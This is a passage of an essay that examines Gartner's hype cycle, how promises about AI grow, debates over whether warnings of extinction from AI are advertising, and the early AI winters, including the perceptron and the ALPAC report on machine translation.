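When maturity is late and weak, the total drops from 1.02 to about 0.22 and then recovers, as in Gartner's curve. The total never falls when maturity is early and strong. Intermediate cases have shallower troughs: the total falls by about a third from its peak when maturity is early but weak (b=1, c=3), and by a little over half when it is late but strong (b=3, c=6).

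The total avoids a fall only if maturity always rises at least as fast as enthusiasm fades. Enthusiasm fades fastest at t=3, at about 0.61 per unit of time, and an S-curve of this kind never climbs faster than b/4. This requires b to be at least about 2.4, so maturity must level off at nearly two and a half times the peak of enthusiasm, and its rise must coincide with the drop in enthusiasm.

Whether there is a trough therefore depends on how early and how strongly real performance arrives. In both cases, the total rises without a break up to t=2, so knowing whether a trough will follow requires measuring performance separately, as METR does for AI with its time horizons.

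### Tests against real technologies

Researchers have tested the model less than its popularity suggests. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined the theories behind the two curves and compared Gartner's reports over time. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's data for technologies that had gone through the cycle and found inconsistencies. They suggested looking for bursts of hype, for example in research spending or patents, within the ordinary S-curve of adoption, and doing so separately for each group involved.

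The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) gives the clearest numbers on how often technologies follow the cycle. It extended a 2016 analysis by the investor Michael Mullany, using the positions Gartner had given dozens of technologies over the decades and its own calculations to track them over time. Perhaps a fifth of the technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that fell into the trough, an estimated six in ten did not rise again.

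These counts are rough. Some of the six in ten may just be slow, and a technology can also vanish from the charts because it has become an ordinary part of other products. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) cites a conflicting result, a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja in which most of 151 technologies went through all five phases. The result presumably depends a lot on what an analyst counts as a trough or a recovery.

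Survivorship bias makes the cycle seem more common than it is. People who defend the model usually mention railways and the internet, which crashed and recovered, rather than Web3 or the prediction that every home would have a 3D printer. A list of technologies that everybody uses today contains no permanent failures, so every trough on it ends in recovery.

In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) closely studied the hypes around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concluded that the patterns "vary a lot". They also found that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels interacted. For instance, a failed product does less damage if people still believe in the field as a whole.

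Internet telephony fits Gartner's curve fairly well. In *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle*, Fenn (2002) listed it among the "long-time trough residents" that were finally moving up through real deployments, and internet calls later became routine. High-temperature superconductors conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier materials, though still far below freezing. Their discovery in 1986 led to talk of loss-free power grids and levitating trains, but decades later their uses remain specialised. Gene therapy caused excitement in the early 1990s, then fell into crisis after a patient died in a trial in 1999. It has since produced approved treatments, mostly for rare diseases.

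Even for one technology, the shape of the hype curve can differ between countries. *Expectations and beliefs in science communication* compared British, Danish and German writing about gene therapy from the early 1990s, when it was supposedly oversold. The strength of over-optimism varied among the three countries. A curve drawn from British newspapers might therefore not describe what Danes or Germans expected.

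*Modeling Hype* (2026) uses system dynamics, a method of simulating how quantities feed back on one another, to test whether a hype cycle could arise on its own from plausible causes. In the model, expectations follow perceived performance, and the media amplify them. Adoption affects how much companies reinvest, and reinvestment improves the technology until it nears a limit. In preliminary simulations, expectations overshot, adoption slowed after performance disappointed, and both recovered as the technology improved. The depth and timing of the trough depended strongly on how responsive the media were, how slowly people adjusted their expectations, and how fast the technology improved with experience.

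This is more realistic than adding two independent curves, because disappointment can reduce investment and so delay the improvement that would end it. Long periods of disappointment and reduced investment in AI are called AI winters. But the modellers have yet to fit the simulation to data from any industry, so they have shown that a hype cycle can happen but not how often it does. The simulated recovery also happens because capability keeps improving, and whether AI will keep improving is disputed.

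### Must a trough and a plateau follow?

The common argument that AI has peaked, so a trough and then a plateau must follow, needs four premises:

1. AI is a single technology with a single curve.
2. Expectations of it have peaked.
3. Every peak leads to a trough.
4. Every trough leads to a plateau of productive use.

AI is a changing collection of techniques, and Pitkäranta and Hyvönen argue that its history is best understood as many overlapping hype cycles. Software agents, for example, attracted great enthusiasm and then disappointment in the 1990s, and a new generation of agents was at the peak of Gartner's AI chart in August 2025. Generative AI was in the trough on the same chart, so a reader could have concluded either that AI had already collapsed or that it was about to.

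A peak is also hard to recognise except in hindsight. The excitement in early 2023 and again in early 2025 looked like a peak once doubts set in, but another wave followed each time. Linden and Fenn themselves allow for several rounds of empty hype before serious growth begins.

A technology can also succeed without going through a trough. The Economist points out that cloud computing went from nothing to success in a fairly straight line, and that solar power and social media seem to have done much the same. Text messaging, one of Linden and Fenn's examples, became popular with little hype.

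People most often take comfort from the last premise, that recovery follows. Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, complains that Bitcoin's supporters regularly show the curve as evidence that a slump is only temporary. If The Economist's estimate is right, a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to climb out. Gartner's own staff can be more careful than the diagram suggests. A speaker in the company's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* says only that a technology "might actually reach" the plateau.

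The model does not fix the plateau's height, so sceptics make the opposite mistake when they assume that a plateau means AI will become a useful but ordinary tool. In the worked example with b=3, the plateau is three times as high as the peak of enthusiasm. Even if all four premises were true, AI could end up either as better office software or as something comparable to the industrial revolution.

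The remaining argument is the much weaker claim that enthusiasm for a new technology often runs ahead of its performance, and that an early disappointment does not prove the technology will fail. This is true, but it doesn't provide a date or a probability.

### Why the curve is hard to disprove

The horizontal axis has no fixed time scale. Linden and Fenn allowed two to four years for "fast-track" technologies, five to eight for normal ones and one or two decades for "long-fuse" ones. In 2025 the Chinese edition of Gartner's AI chart, *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线*, described three to five years as common.

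Truong found the entire hype cycle in tweets about generative AI from the hundred days after ChatGPT's launch. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average tone of the tweets rose to about 0.37 around day 30, fell to 0.24 roughly a month later and then rose slightly to settle near 0.27. Truong interpreted the last rise as the model's enlightenment and productivity stages, and concluded that the data validated the model. But day 100 was 10 March 2023, before GPT-4 came out and months before Gartner put generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle that August.

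Researchers can study much the same material and find no hype cycle. Brattström and Hamadi studied 200,000 posts on the same platform from ChatGPT's first five months. University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026) reports that they found "an unusual event" that broke the normal pattern. Because anyone could try ChatGPT immediately, people taught one another what it could do and rejected the wildest predictions.

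The vertical axis is also vague. Linden and Fenn labelled it "visibility", while Gartner now says it measures expectations. The two may move in opposite directions, since a technology can be highly visible because people are complaining about it. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, criticise this ambiguity and note that researchers have used patents, media coverage and media searches as measures.

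Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle curve by agreeing on its hype and maturity. According to Linden and Fenn, early positions depend more on hype and later ones more on maturity. Because of this shift, it is unclear whether a recovery from the trough reflects renewed hype or a more mature technology.

Linden and Fenn also named almost every exception to the cycle. "Fast-track" technologies skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, keep cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghosts" work but lack users. Video on demand was one in 2003, though many people now watch television that way. "Extinct" technologies lose to a competitor before they mature. Each category is reasonable, but together they cover steady growth, repeated failure, indefinite delay and extinction, so almost any history fits the model in hindsight.

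### The case for using it anyway

The best defence of the hype cycle is that it was meant as advice for managers and is sensible as such. Linden and Fenn warn companies against buying a technology because it is fashionable or ignoring it because it has gone out of fashion. They think the chart is most useful for explaining to colleagues why a company's technology planners disagree with what newspapers report. They recommend choosing between technologies with other methods that rate the options directly.

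Gartner also tells its clients to consider their own appetite for risk, with cautious companies waiting longer than adventurous ones. This advice helps with the many technologies that recover late or never. If four in ten come back from the trough, a cheap trial may well be worthwhile when a large investment isn't. A reminder that technologies can recover would have helped a software company about to give up on coding agents in late 2025, but it would have been just as encouraging to a company betting on home 3D printing. A manager still needs evidence about the particular technology to tell which situation they are in.

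### Generative AI on the charts from 2023 to 2026

Gartner's placements of generative AI can be judged as forecasts because Gartner published them before anyone knew the outcome. In August 2023, it put the technology at the peak of inflated expectations (BigDATAwire, *GenAI Re-Debuts Atop Gartner's 2023 Hype Cycle*, 2023). It estimated that generative AI would reach the plateau in two to five years (Neowin, *Generative AI has reached the peak of inflated expectations*), or between August 2025 and August 2028.

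In 2024 Gartner moved generative AI past the peak and said that investment in AI had "reached a new high", as quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting 'Trough of Disillusionment'*. Yet that August, Gartner (2024) put generative AI in finance at the peak on another chart. It is reasonable to give different uses different positions, but doing so makes it more likely that at least one chart will look right.

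Reports differed on where generative AI stood in the hype cycle in 2025. Fudzilla's *Gartner says GenAI hits a "Trough of Disillusionment"* (2025) placed it in the trough by April, but in July eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough* (2025) described it as still on the way there. Gartner's evidence was that organisations had spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, and that fewer than 30% of their AI leaders said their chief executives were happy with the return. By late August BigDATAwire (2025) also placed it in the trough, adding that only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for AI.

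In 2023, when enthusiasm was high, Gartner correctly predicted the disappointment that many corporate buyers later felt. But this was not a very difficult prediction, and the trough looked nothing like the one Linden and Fenn had described. Gartner itself expected worldwide spending on generative AI to reach $644 billion in 2025, 76.4% more than the year before.

Adoption does not match the 2003 description either. Gartner (2023) forecast that more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2023. Under the 2003 thresholds, a technology with less than 5% adoption is in the trough and one with 30% is entering the plateau. Generative AI could hardly have been in the trough in 2025 if its use was growing anywhere near as fast as Gartner forecast. The comparison is imperfect because the 80% would include companies that had only tried generative AI, but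 the gap is large.

Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026), in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, checked Gartner's verdict against public data on venture capital, new start-ups, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. According to *Has the AI hype peaked?*, an account from Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez works, media attention fluctuated but there was strong growth overall. Website traffic dipped in 2023, and the researchers suspected that university holidays were part of the reason. They call the work exploratory. Their data count against a general collapse of interest but cannot rule out disappointment inside companies, because investors may keep investing heavily while customers complain.

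By July 2026, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) rated large language models the most mature technology on its chart and predicted that AI assistants and applications would reach the plateau soon. This is consistent with the window given in 2023, but it is weak support for the curve because that window was three years wide and Gartner's analysts also decide when a technology has reached the plateau.

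Agents were a harder test of the model. Gartner had put them at the peak in August 2025, so the next step on the curve was a slide into the trough. Doubts that autumn seemed to confirm this, until coding agents won programmers over in December. Across business as a whole, however, Gartner (2026) found in October 2026 that only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, though more than 60% expected to within two years. It also expected companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Anyone can check that forecast without deciding where agents are on the curve.

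## Why promises grow: interests, sincere belief and the need for funds

Linden and Fenn blamed the first peak of Gartner's curve mainly on the media. Scientists, companies and officials also make large promises about technology, often before journalists take an interest, and they usually need something in return. Sociologists have studied these promises since the early 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Much of their work suggests that expectations can go beyond the evidence even when everyone involved is honest.

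### The promise-requirement cycle

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, studied a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. His central claim was that promises turn into requirements: people who win support with a promise later have to keep it. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, sketch this as a cycle, which runs roughly as follows:

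1. Researchers or companies describe what a technology might do one day. The picture is vague, because nobody has built the thing yet.
2. Funders or managers take an interest and turn the picture into requirements, such as a function that a device must perform.
3. The researchers get a "protected space", meaning money and time to work on the problem before it pays.
4. They report what they have achieved.
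5. Both sides adjust. The researchers may make a more specific promise and get another round of money, or they may have to explain a shortfall, promise less or stop.

After several rounds, the promise and the product may match more closely, though Borup and Konrad warn that this does not always happen. Someone who buys a washing machine soon finds out whether the maker's promise was true, but it may take decades to find out whether a new field of research will deliver what its funders were promised.

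Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, notes that results can fall far short of the original promise, as long as they convince the funder to pay for another round. He also admits that the cycle doesn't always work this way. Some projects deliver and still lose their funding, because investors find the results dull or an established industry dislikes them. Others keep their funding for years without delivering. These cases are awkward for the theory, because projects are hardly required to deliver if funders can postpone the requirement forever.

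A promise can also go unmet even though the technology eventually succeeds. European governments and manufacturers backed their own standard for high-definition television, HD-MAC, largely because they feared leaving the market to Japan, and abandoned it in 1993. High-definition television reached European homes more than a decade later, in digital form.

### Expectations that help to come true

Sociologists call an expectation "performative" if stating it helps to bring about what it describes. The classic example is Robert Merton's bank run, in which depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their savings and so make it fail. Expectations can affect technologies in a similar way, through what van Lente and colleagues call the "performative force of expectations".

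In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly explains the mechanism with four effects that the economist Brian Arthur described. A technology with many early users gains complementary products, becomes cheaper to make as production grows, improves as people learn to use it, and becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Rivals without early support stop improving, so the winner later seems to have been the obvious choice all along. Joly thinks this happened in agricultural research, where genetically modified crops crowded out methods based on ecology.

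Something similar happened in AI after researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that language models improve as they get larger. Companies that believed this bought the chips to train larger models, and the models did improve. But their belief could not determine the result. Governments and companies also invested in high-temperature superconductors, for example, and there is still no loss-free power grid.

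### Why so many people promise the same thing

Borup and Konrad hold that influential expectations are always shared and often contain a script with a role for each participant. In the usual script for AI, laboratories build the technology, investors pay for it, and governments try not to fall behind.

In a 2006 study of electronic commerce and interactive television, Kornelia Konrad found that an expectation can become so common in public discussion that companies have to respond to it whether or not they believe it. A manager who privately doubts AI still has to tell shareholders what the company is doing about it, and each company that responds gives others another reason to do the same. A hundred companies with an AI strategy are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent assessments would be. Likewise, when some companies withdraw, others lose a reason to stay, even if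 the technology has not changed.

The need for funds also encourages bigger promises. Audétat describes how the sociologist Ulrike Felt compared newspaper coverage of high-temperature superconductivity in four countries between 1987 and 1989. American universities depended on public support, and American newspapers printed technological dreams and stories about competition with Japan. In Switzerland, Germany and Austria, scientists saw no need to reach a wider public, and the press mostly kept to technical details, although the discovery had come from a laboratory in Zurich. The physics was the same everywhere, so it cannot explain the difference in coverage, though other differences between the countries might. Felt also found that scientists had helped to create the excitement, because publicity helped them compete for money.

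Competition for research money has grown since. Audétat cites estimates from the 2010s that only 13 to 17% of applications succeeded, and at those rates a modest proposal looks unlikely to be funded. AI researchers were familiar with this pressure long before ChatGPT. *Research as Resistance* (Sramek and Yatani, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who called AI "a story we computer scientists made up to help us get funding".

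Selection alone can inflate promises, although Lanier makes the inflation sound deliberate. Suppose ten founders honestly estimate when AI will be able to do a certain job, and their answers run every two years from 2028 to 2046. Investors cannot tell who is right, so they back the three who expect the earliest success. The public then hears from companies whose average estimate is 2030, even though the average of all ten is 2037 and no founder exaggerated. People who share the founders' optimism are also the most likely to apply for jobs at these companies, which makes the early dates look even more widely accepted.

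### The certainty trough

People's distance from the work also affects how much they believe. For his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them, and had doubts. Opponents of the missiles and supporters of rival weapons such as bombers also had doubts. The most confident people were those in between, who were committed to the missiles and relied on the figures but had not produced them. On a graph of doubt against distance from the work, these people sit in a dip, which MacKenzie called the "certainty trough" (unrelated to Gartner's trough).

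For AI, the people in the dip should be investors, ministers and enthusiastic users. Some events of 2025 fit this pattern. Altman had to dampen his fans' expectations in January, and Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, dismissed agents in October.

The events of 2026 fit MacKenzie's trough badly. Anthropic's staff reported a much larger speedup from AI than METR had measured, and many of the people most convinced that enormous changes were coming soon worked at AI companies. One reason may be that MacKenzie's engineers were judging a machine that already existed, while AI researchers can know every fault of the present model and still expect next year's to be much better. AI researchers also tend to own shares in their employers, so they are both close to the technology and committed to it, and the trough doesn't clearly predict how certain such people will be.

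### One turn of the cycle at OpenAI

OpenAI promised to build AGI that benefits all of humanity. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with the company in January 2023, and in April 2025 investors agreed to put in up to $40 billion more. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, this was the largest funding round a private technology start-up had ever raised. The promise also attracted staff, who are paid partly in equity and so have a personal interest in other people believing it.

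People then set different standards for judging whether the promise had been met. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial benchmark for AGI of at least $100 billion in profits. Altman gave the public a loose deadline when he said that the first agents might join the workforce in 2025. Many people thought GPT-5 and that autumn's agents fell short of what OpenAI had promised. In the week GPT-5 came out, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", seven months after writing that OpenAI knew how to build it.

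A missed deadline can cause disappointment even when the technology is improving fast. For example, a laboratory might have agents that can do one-hour tasks in January, with the length doubling every six months. If it promised eight-hour tasks by the following January, it would publicly fail, because the agents would manage only four hours, even though that is four times the length they managed a year earlier. They would reach eight hours in July, when fewer people would be checking. If the laboratory had promised three hours, the same agents would have been considered a success. Disappointment depends on the gap between promise and performance on a particular day, so it is a poor measure of the rate of progress.

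Investment in AI kept growing after the disappointment of 2025, which a simple version of the cycle would not predict. The likely explanation is that many members of the public were waiting for something like an artificial employee, while fast-growing revenue was enough for investors.

### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that hype about AGI does not follow the usual cycle. Ordinary hype depends on people's fear of missing an opportunity that will soon close. In what he calls deep hype, uncertainty keeps the opportunity open for decades. He counts nine uncertainties, four of them about AGI itself: what it is, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. A company that promises AGI can point to another use or a later date, whereas one that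 promises a particular drug has little to fall back on if the drug fails.

He has a point about definitions, as Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived showed. But his wider theory needs to be tested with evidence that could count against it, some of which already exists.

The theory implies that promoters keep postponing the date, which Belsunces Gonçalves calls an "ever-receding technological horizon", but his own sources include a counterexample. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028, and he still gave that date in 2023. In 2026 Lifland and his colleagues moved their dates closer. The theory also implies that hardly anyone can check the promises in the present, but the AI Futures Project published numerical predictions about AI and then graded them.

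The claim that vagueness attracts money is harder to test. Belsunces Gonçalves cites vague statements from industry leaders alongside enormous funding rounds, which shows that the two occurred together. To show that the vagueness attracted the funding, he would need to compare AGI companies with equally promising companies that made precise claims, or find out what investors believed when they made their decisions. If investment followed revenue and measured capability, his theory would be much weaker.

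He also relies on the premise that AGI is not technically feasible. He cites five works for the claim that current methods cannot produce it, two of which predate ChatGPT. Coding agents that complete substantial projects make his claim that AGI is "almost entirely speculative" hard to maintain, though they do not prove that AGI is feasible.

The most serious problem is that he counts contradictory statements as the same hype. Altman warned the US Senate about AGI. The investor Marc Andreessen wants no restraint on AI, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants everyone to shut it down. If promises, warnings, calls for regulation and attacks on regulation all count as deep hype, then no statement about AGI could be evidence against the idea.

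Belsunces Gonçalves belongs to a European group of researchers who call their subject "hype studies" and held their first conference in Barcelona in September 2025. Another member, Michalec, argues in *Will the bubble burst?* (2025) that innovators rename old ideas to escape old criticisms. Her examples are "smart cities", "connected cities" and "digital twins", which she regards as similar plans for using sensors and digital maps in towns. This claim is easier to test than deep hype, because one can check whether the renamed product does anything its predecessor couldn't. The coding agents of late 2025, for example, could do far more than the "agents" of the 1990s, so in that field at least, repeating the old criticism was not enough.

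### Why frightening stories spread

Borup and Konrad thought in 2004 that most fields of technology produced more positive expectations than negative ones. AI has not followed this pattern. Audétat suggests this is because the amount to read and watch has grown much faster than the attention people can give it. On this account, scientists had been promising to cure cancer and stop ageing for so long that people no longer believed in bright futures, and stories of disruption seemed fresher and more credible.

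Audétat's main example is an estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, who in September 2013 put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. They had analysed 702 occupations to find out which tasks machines might be able to do, not to predict what employers would do. A few months later the estimate appeared in a headline as a forecast that 47% of *all* jobs *will* be automated by 2034. In 2014 the Pew Research Center published experts' predictions that new jobs would balance the losses, but hardly anyone noticed. An OECD report later put the share of US jobs at risk at only 9%. By then a boy of about sixteen had told Audétat that what he was learning at school would be useless.

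Audétat says that big technology companies were the main source of these frightening stories, but his own examples count against this. They include two academics, a bank, a consultancy, a historian and a French physician who appeared in the media every day. Most of them stood to gain attention rather than sales of AI, which fits his theory about attention well.

Frightening forecasts are not the only ones that attract attention. A forecaster of superintelligence who changes his mind is also a good story, and newspapers exaggerated how far Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline.

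### Is talk of extinction a form of advertising?

Many critics believe that AI companies warn about superintelligence in order to sell AI. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. To say that AI could outthink or kill everyone is to say that it is extremely powerful.
2. A reputation for power brings AI companies attention, investment and influence over the rules.
3. Company leaders who warn of these dangers therefore profit from the warnings.
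4. They issue the warnings because of the profit.
5. So the warnings are advertising, and nobody needs to take the danger seriously.

Few authors defend all five steps. Sramek and Yatani claim only that people can use talk of danger to attract more attention and investment. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that such talk also lets company leaders pose as guardians of humanity. He mentions Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers a digital identity system for a world full of AI, so Altman sells both the problem and a solution.

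The historian Lee Vinsel made a different complaint in a 2021 essay, that academics and journalists accept companies' boasts about their technology and turn the hopes into fears. He called this "criti-hype". It can happen without any scheming by the companies, but the boasts must be false or unsupported. If there is good evidence that a system can break into computer networks, for example, someone who worries about it is not spreading criti-hype.

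The first step of the advertising argument is reasonable, and the second is partly true. Danger can make a product attractive if governments see it as a weapon, or if the seller claims to be the only one who can build it safely. But companies usually play down the harm their products do, as tobacco companies did for decades. Andreessen has as strong a financial interest in AI as almost anyone, and he calls slowing it down "a form of murder". If investors profit from warnings about AI, it is hard to explain why he attacks those warnings.

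The third step applies to company leaders but not to many of the other people who warn. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. But people with no product to sell can still have an interest in warning. Organisations that study extinction need donors who are afraid of it. In March 2023 Elon Musk, a generous funder of the Future of Life Institute, signed its letter calling for a pause. Less than four months later, he announced his own AI company.

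The fourth step is weak because motives are hard to establish. Belsunces Gonçalves says that the pause letter came six days after Altman's Senate testimony, but it came out almost eight weeks before. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He may have been sincere then and found the belief profitable later. A person can easily be both sincere and self-interested, and someone whose salary depends on a belief has little reason to examine it.

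The conclusion would not follow even if the first four steps were true. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and that a company head would issue a warning with 90% probability if the danger were real and 80% if it were not. The warning should raise your estimate only to about 11%. A researcher with nothing to sell might warn with 60% probability if the danger were real and 10% if it were not, so that warning alone should raise your estimate from 10% to 40%. If company leaders would say the same thing whatever they knew, their warnings should leave your estimate at 10%, and their interest in the matter is no reason to lower it.

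A frightening story that sold well has been broadly right before. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, though Audétat notes that ten years later Wells thought practical uses of atomic science might be centuries away. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in the early 1930s, and it encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that the Nazis might build a bomb first.

Critics also object that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Belsunces Gonçalves borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that hide urgent ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this objection in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.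 The experiments covered only public opinion, so they do not rule out that politicians with limited time could neglect one problem for the other.

Sceptics have interests as well. The psychologist Gary Marcus testified at the same Senate hearing as Altman and said that AGI was not close. His prominence as a doubter was a good reason to invite him. Sramek and Yatani admit that academics can profit from a wave of hype much as early investors do, and that companies can treat criticism as another form of attention. Michalec acknowledges that researchers like her repackage their work for different audiences. People on both sides have interests, so having one is not enough to discredit a claim.

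### Law and public money

Governments respond to promises before anyone can check them. Joly points out that officials who promote a technology also have to protect the public from it, and that debate then tends to narrow to whether people are for or against the technology. In 2004 an under-secretary at the US Department of Commerce argued that it would be unethical to halt nanotechnology, because it might feed the hungry and enable the blind to see. Andreessen argues the same way about AI when he assumes the benefits and concludes that any delay would lead to deaths. Some advocates of a ban assume catastrophe instead. Neither argument helps a legislator much without an estimate of how likely the outcome is and how much a delay would change it.

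In April 2025 Michalec complained that politicians in the United States, Britain and Hong Kong were announcing civil service cuts in the name of automation. Such cuts take effect whether or not the promised software works. *Pacing the frontier*, the 2026 statement by AI companies' employees, called for action based on a warning rather than a promise. Many of the signatories presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, although limits on development could also protect established companies from new competitors.

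The European Union awarded about a billion euros each to graphene research and the Human Brain Project, after what Audétat describes as campaigns of promising. Arie Rip, who supervised van Lente's thesis, has imagined funders losing patience and demanding proof that an idea works before paying for it. This would discourage empty promises, but also research that needs money before it can prove anything. Some French scientists have proposed awarding funds by lottery instead. A bold application would then have no advantage over a modest one, but funders would give up whatever ability they have to tell good research from bad.

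## AI winters: earlier collapses of confidence in AI

AI winters were years in which research funding and confidence in AI fell sharply after funders lost patience. A winter differs from a fall in share prices, which lowers the value of AI companies but may not affect research budgets. It also differs from a technical plateau, in which AI systems stop improving even if funding continues. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) includes warnings from the Bank of England and the IMF among the signs of a possible winter, although those warnings were about a financial bubble.

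Research can advance while funders put their money elsewhere, though Pitkäranta and Hyvönen include reduced progress in their definition of an AI winter. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that a loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. Researchers developed neural networks, the basis of today's language models, for years under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

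An archived version of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* lists two major winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Historians agree that the second happened, but Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the first never did.

### The perceptron and Simon's forecasts

On 13 July 1958 the New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The "brain" was the perceptron, a machine by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that sorted images using 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by changing the weights when it makes a mistake.

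In the summer of 1958, Rosenblatt (1958) announced a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". His article was hype by the definition used here, regardless of what the newspapers added. Rosenblatt (1962) later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published proofs of what simple perceptrons cannot do. For example, a simple perceptron cannot detect whether exactly one of two lights is on. It gives the lights weights *a* and *b*, adds the weights of those that are on, and outputs yes if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. The output must be no when both lights are off, so *t* is at least 0. It must be yes when either light is on alone, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. Then *a* + *b*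 is also greater than *t*, and the output is wrongly yes when both lights are on.

Networks with several layers do not have this limit, but many people thought the book's criticism applied to all neural networks. Papert later retold the episode as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*. In it, the "artificial sister" wants all the money of "Lord DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, and sends Minsky and Papert to kill the "natural sister", neural networks. Although this is a fable, Papert is admitting that competition for funds mattered as well as mathematics.

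The researchers who programmed computers with explicit rules made large promises too. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote that machines would be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". He expected that within ten years they would match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information. Both forecasts, due by 1985 and 1970, were badly wrong.

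### What ALPAC measured

Machine translation was the first branch of AI to lose its funding. In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which funded the research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) considered how good the translations were, what they cost and whether anyone needed them.

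To assess quality, it relied on a study by the American Institutes for Research, in which people read Russian scientific documents in three versions: a human translation, an Air Force machine translation, and the machine translation corrected by an editor. The table shows how readers of the machine versions did compared with readers of the human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
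|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Uncorrected machine translation was usable but poor, and correcting it removed the savings. With human correction, it cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. A government service that used freelancers charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and ALPAC judged its work better.

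The committee also found no shortage of translators. About 500 were registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The government had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related research, but even a perfect machine would have saved relatively little, because the government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation of all kinds.

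Early demonstrations had misled people. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating selected Russian sentences into English, with results such as "The quality of crude oil is determined by calory content." Ten years later, machine translations of general scientific text were harder to read than those in the demonstration. ALPAC called the early results "deceptively encouraging" because the researchers had tested the machines on simple or selected text.

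The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help and that "none is in immediate prospect". But it did not call the goal impossible, and it quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. Language models now routinely translate scientific papers.

ALPAC asked the government to fund two kinds of work, though it is often remembered for telling the government to stop funding machine translation. On the last page of its report, which the National Academies Press has put online as *Recommendations*, the committee asked for money for computational linguistics "as science", without regard to any immediate use in translation, and for practical improvements to translation, including tools that help human translators. In one German experiment, translators without a computer-made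 glossary of the technical terms in their text took 66% longer on average than those with one.

A covering letter shows that officials feared the report might end support for computational linguistics. To prevent this, the committee's chairman, John Pierce, proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the field, more than the average of $2 million a year that had gone to machine translation and related work. The committee thus wanted to move money from machine translation, which did not work, to the research it thought machine translation needed.

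Funders mostly acted on the criticism. Hutchins (1996) notes that most funded research on language processing had been on full-scale machine translation, so the wider field had little other funding. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that only a few American institutions still had translation projects, and wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose". Some work continued, for example at Wayne State University, according to the translation company Pangeanic.

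### Lighthill's two months of reading

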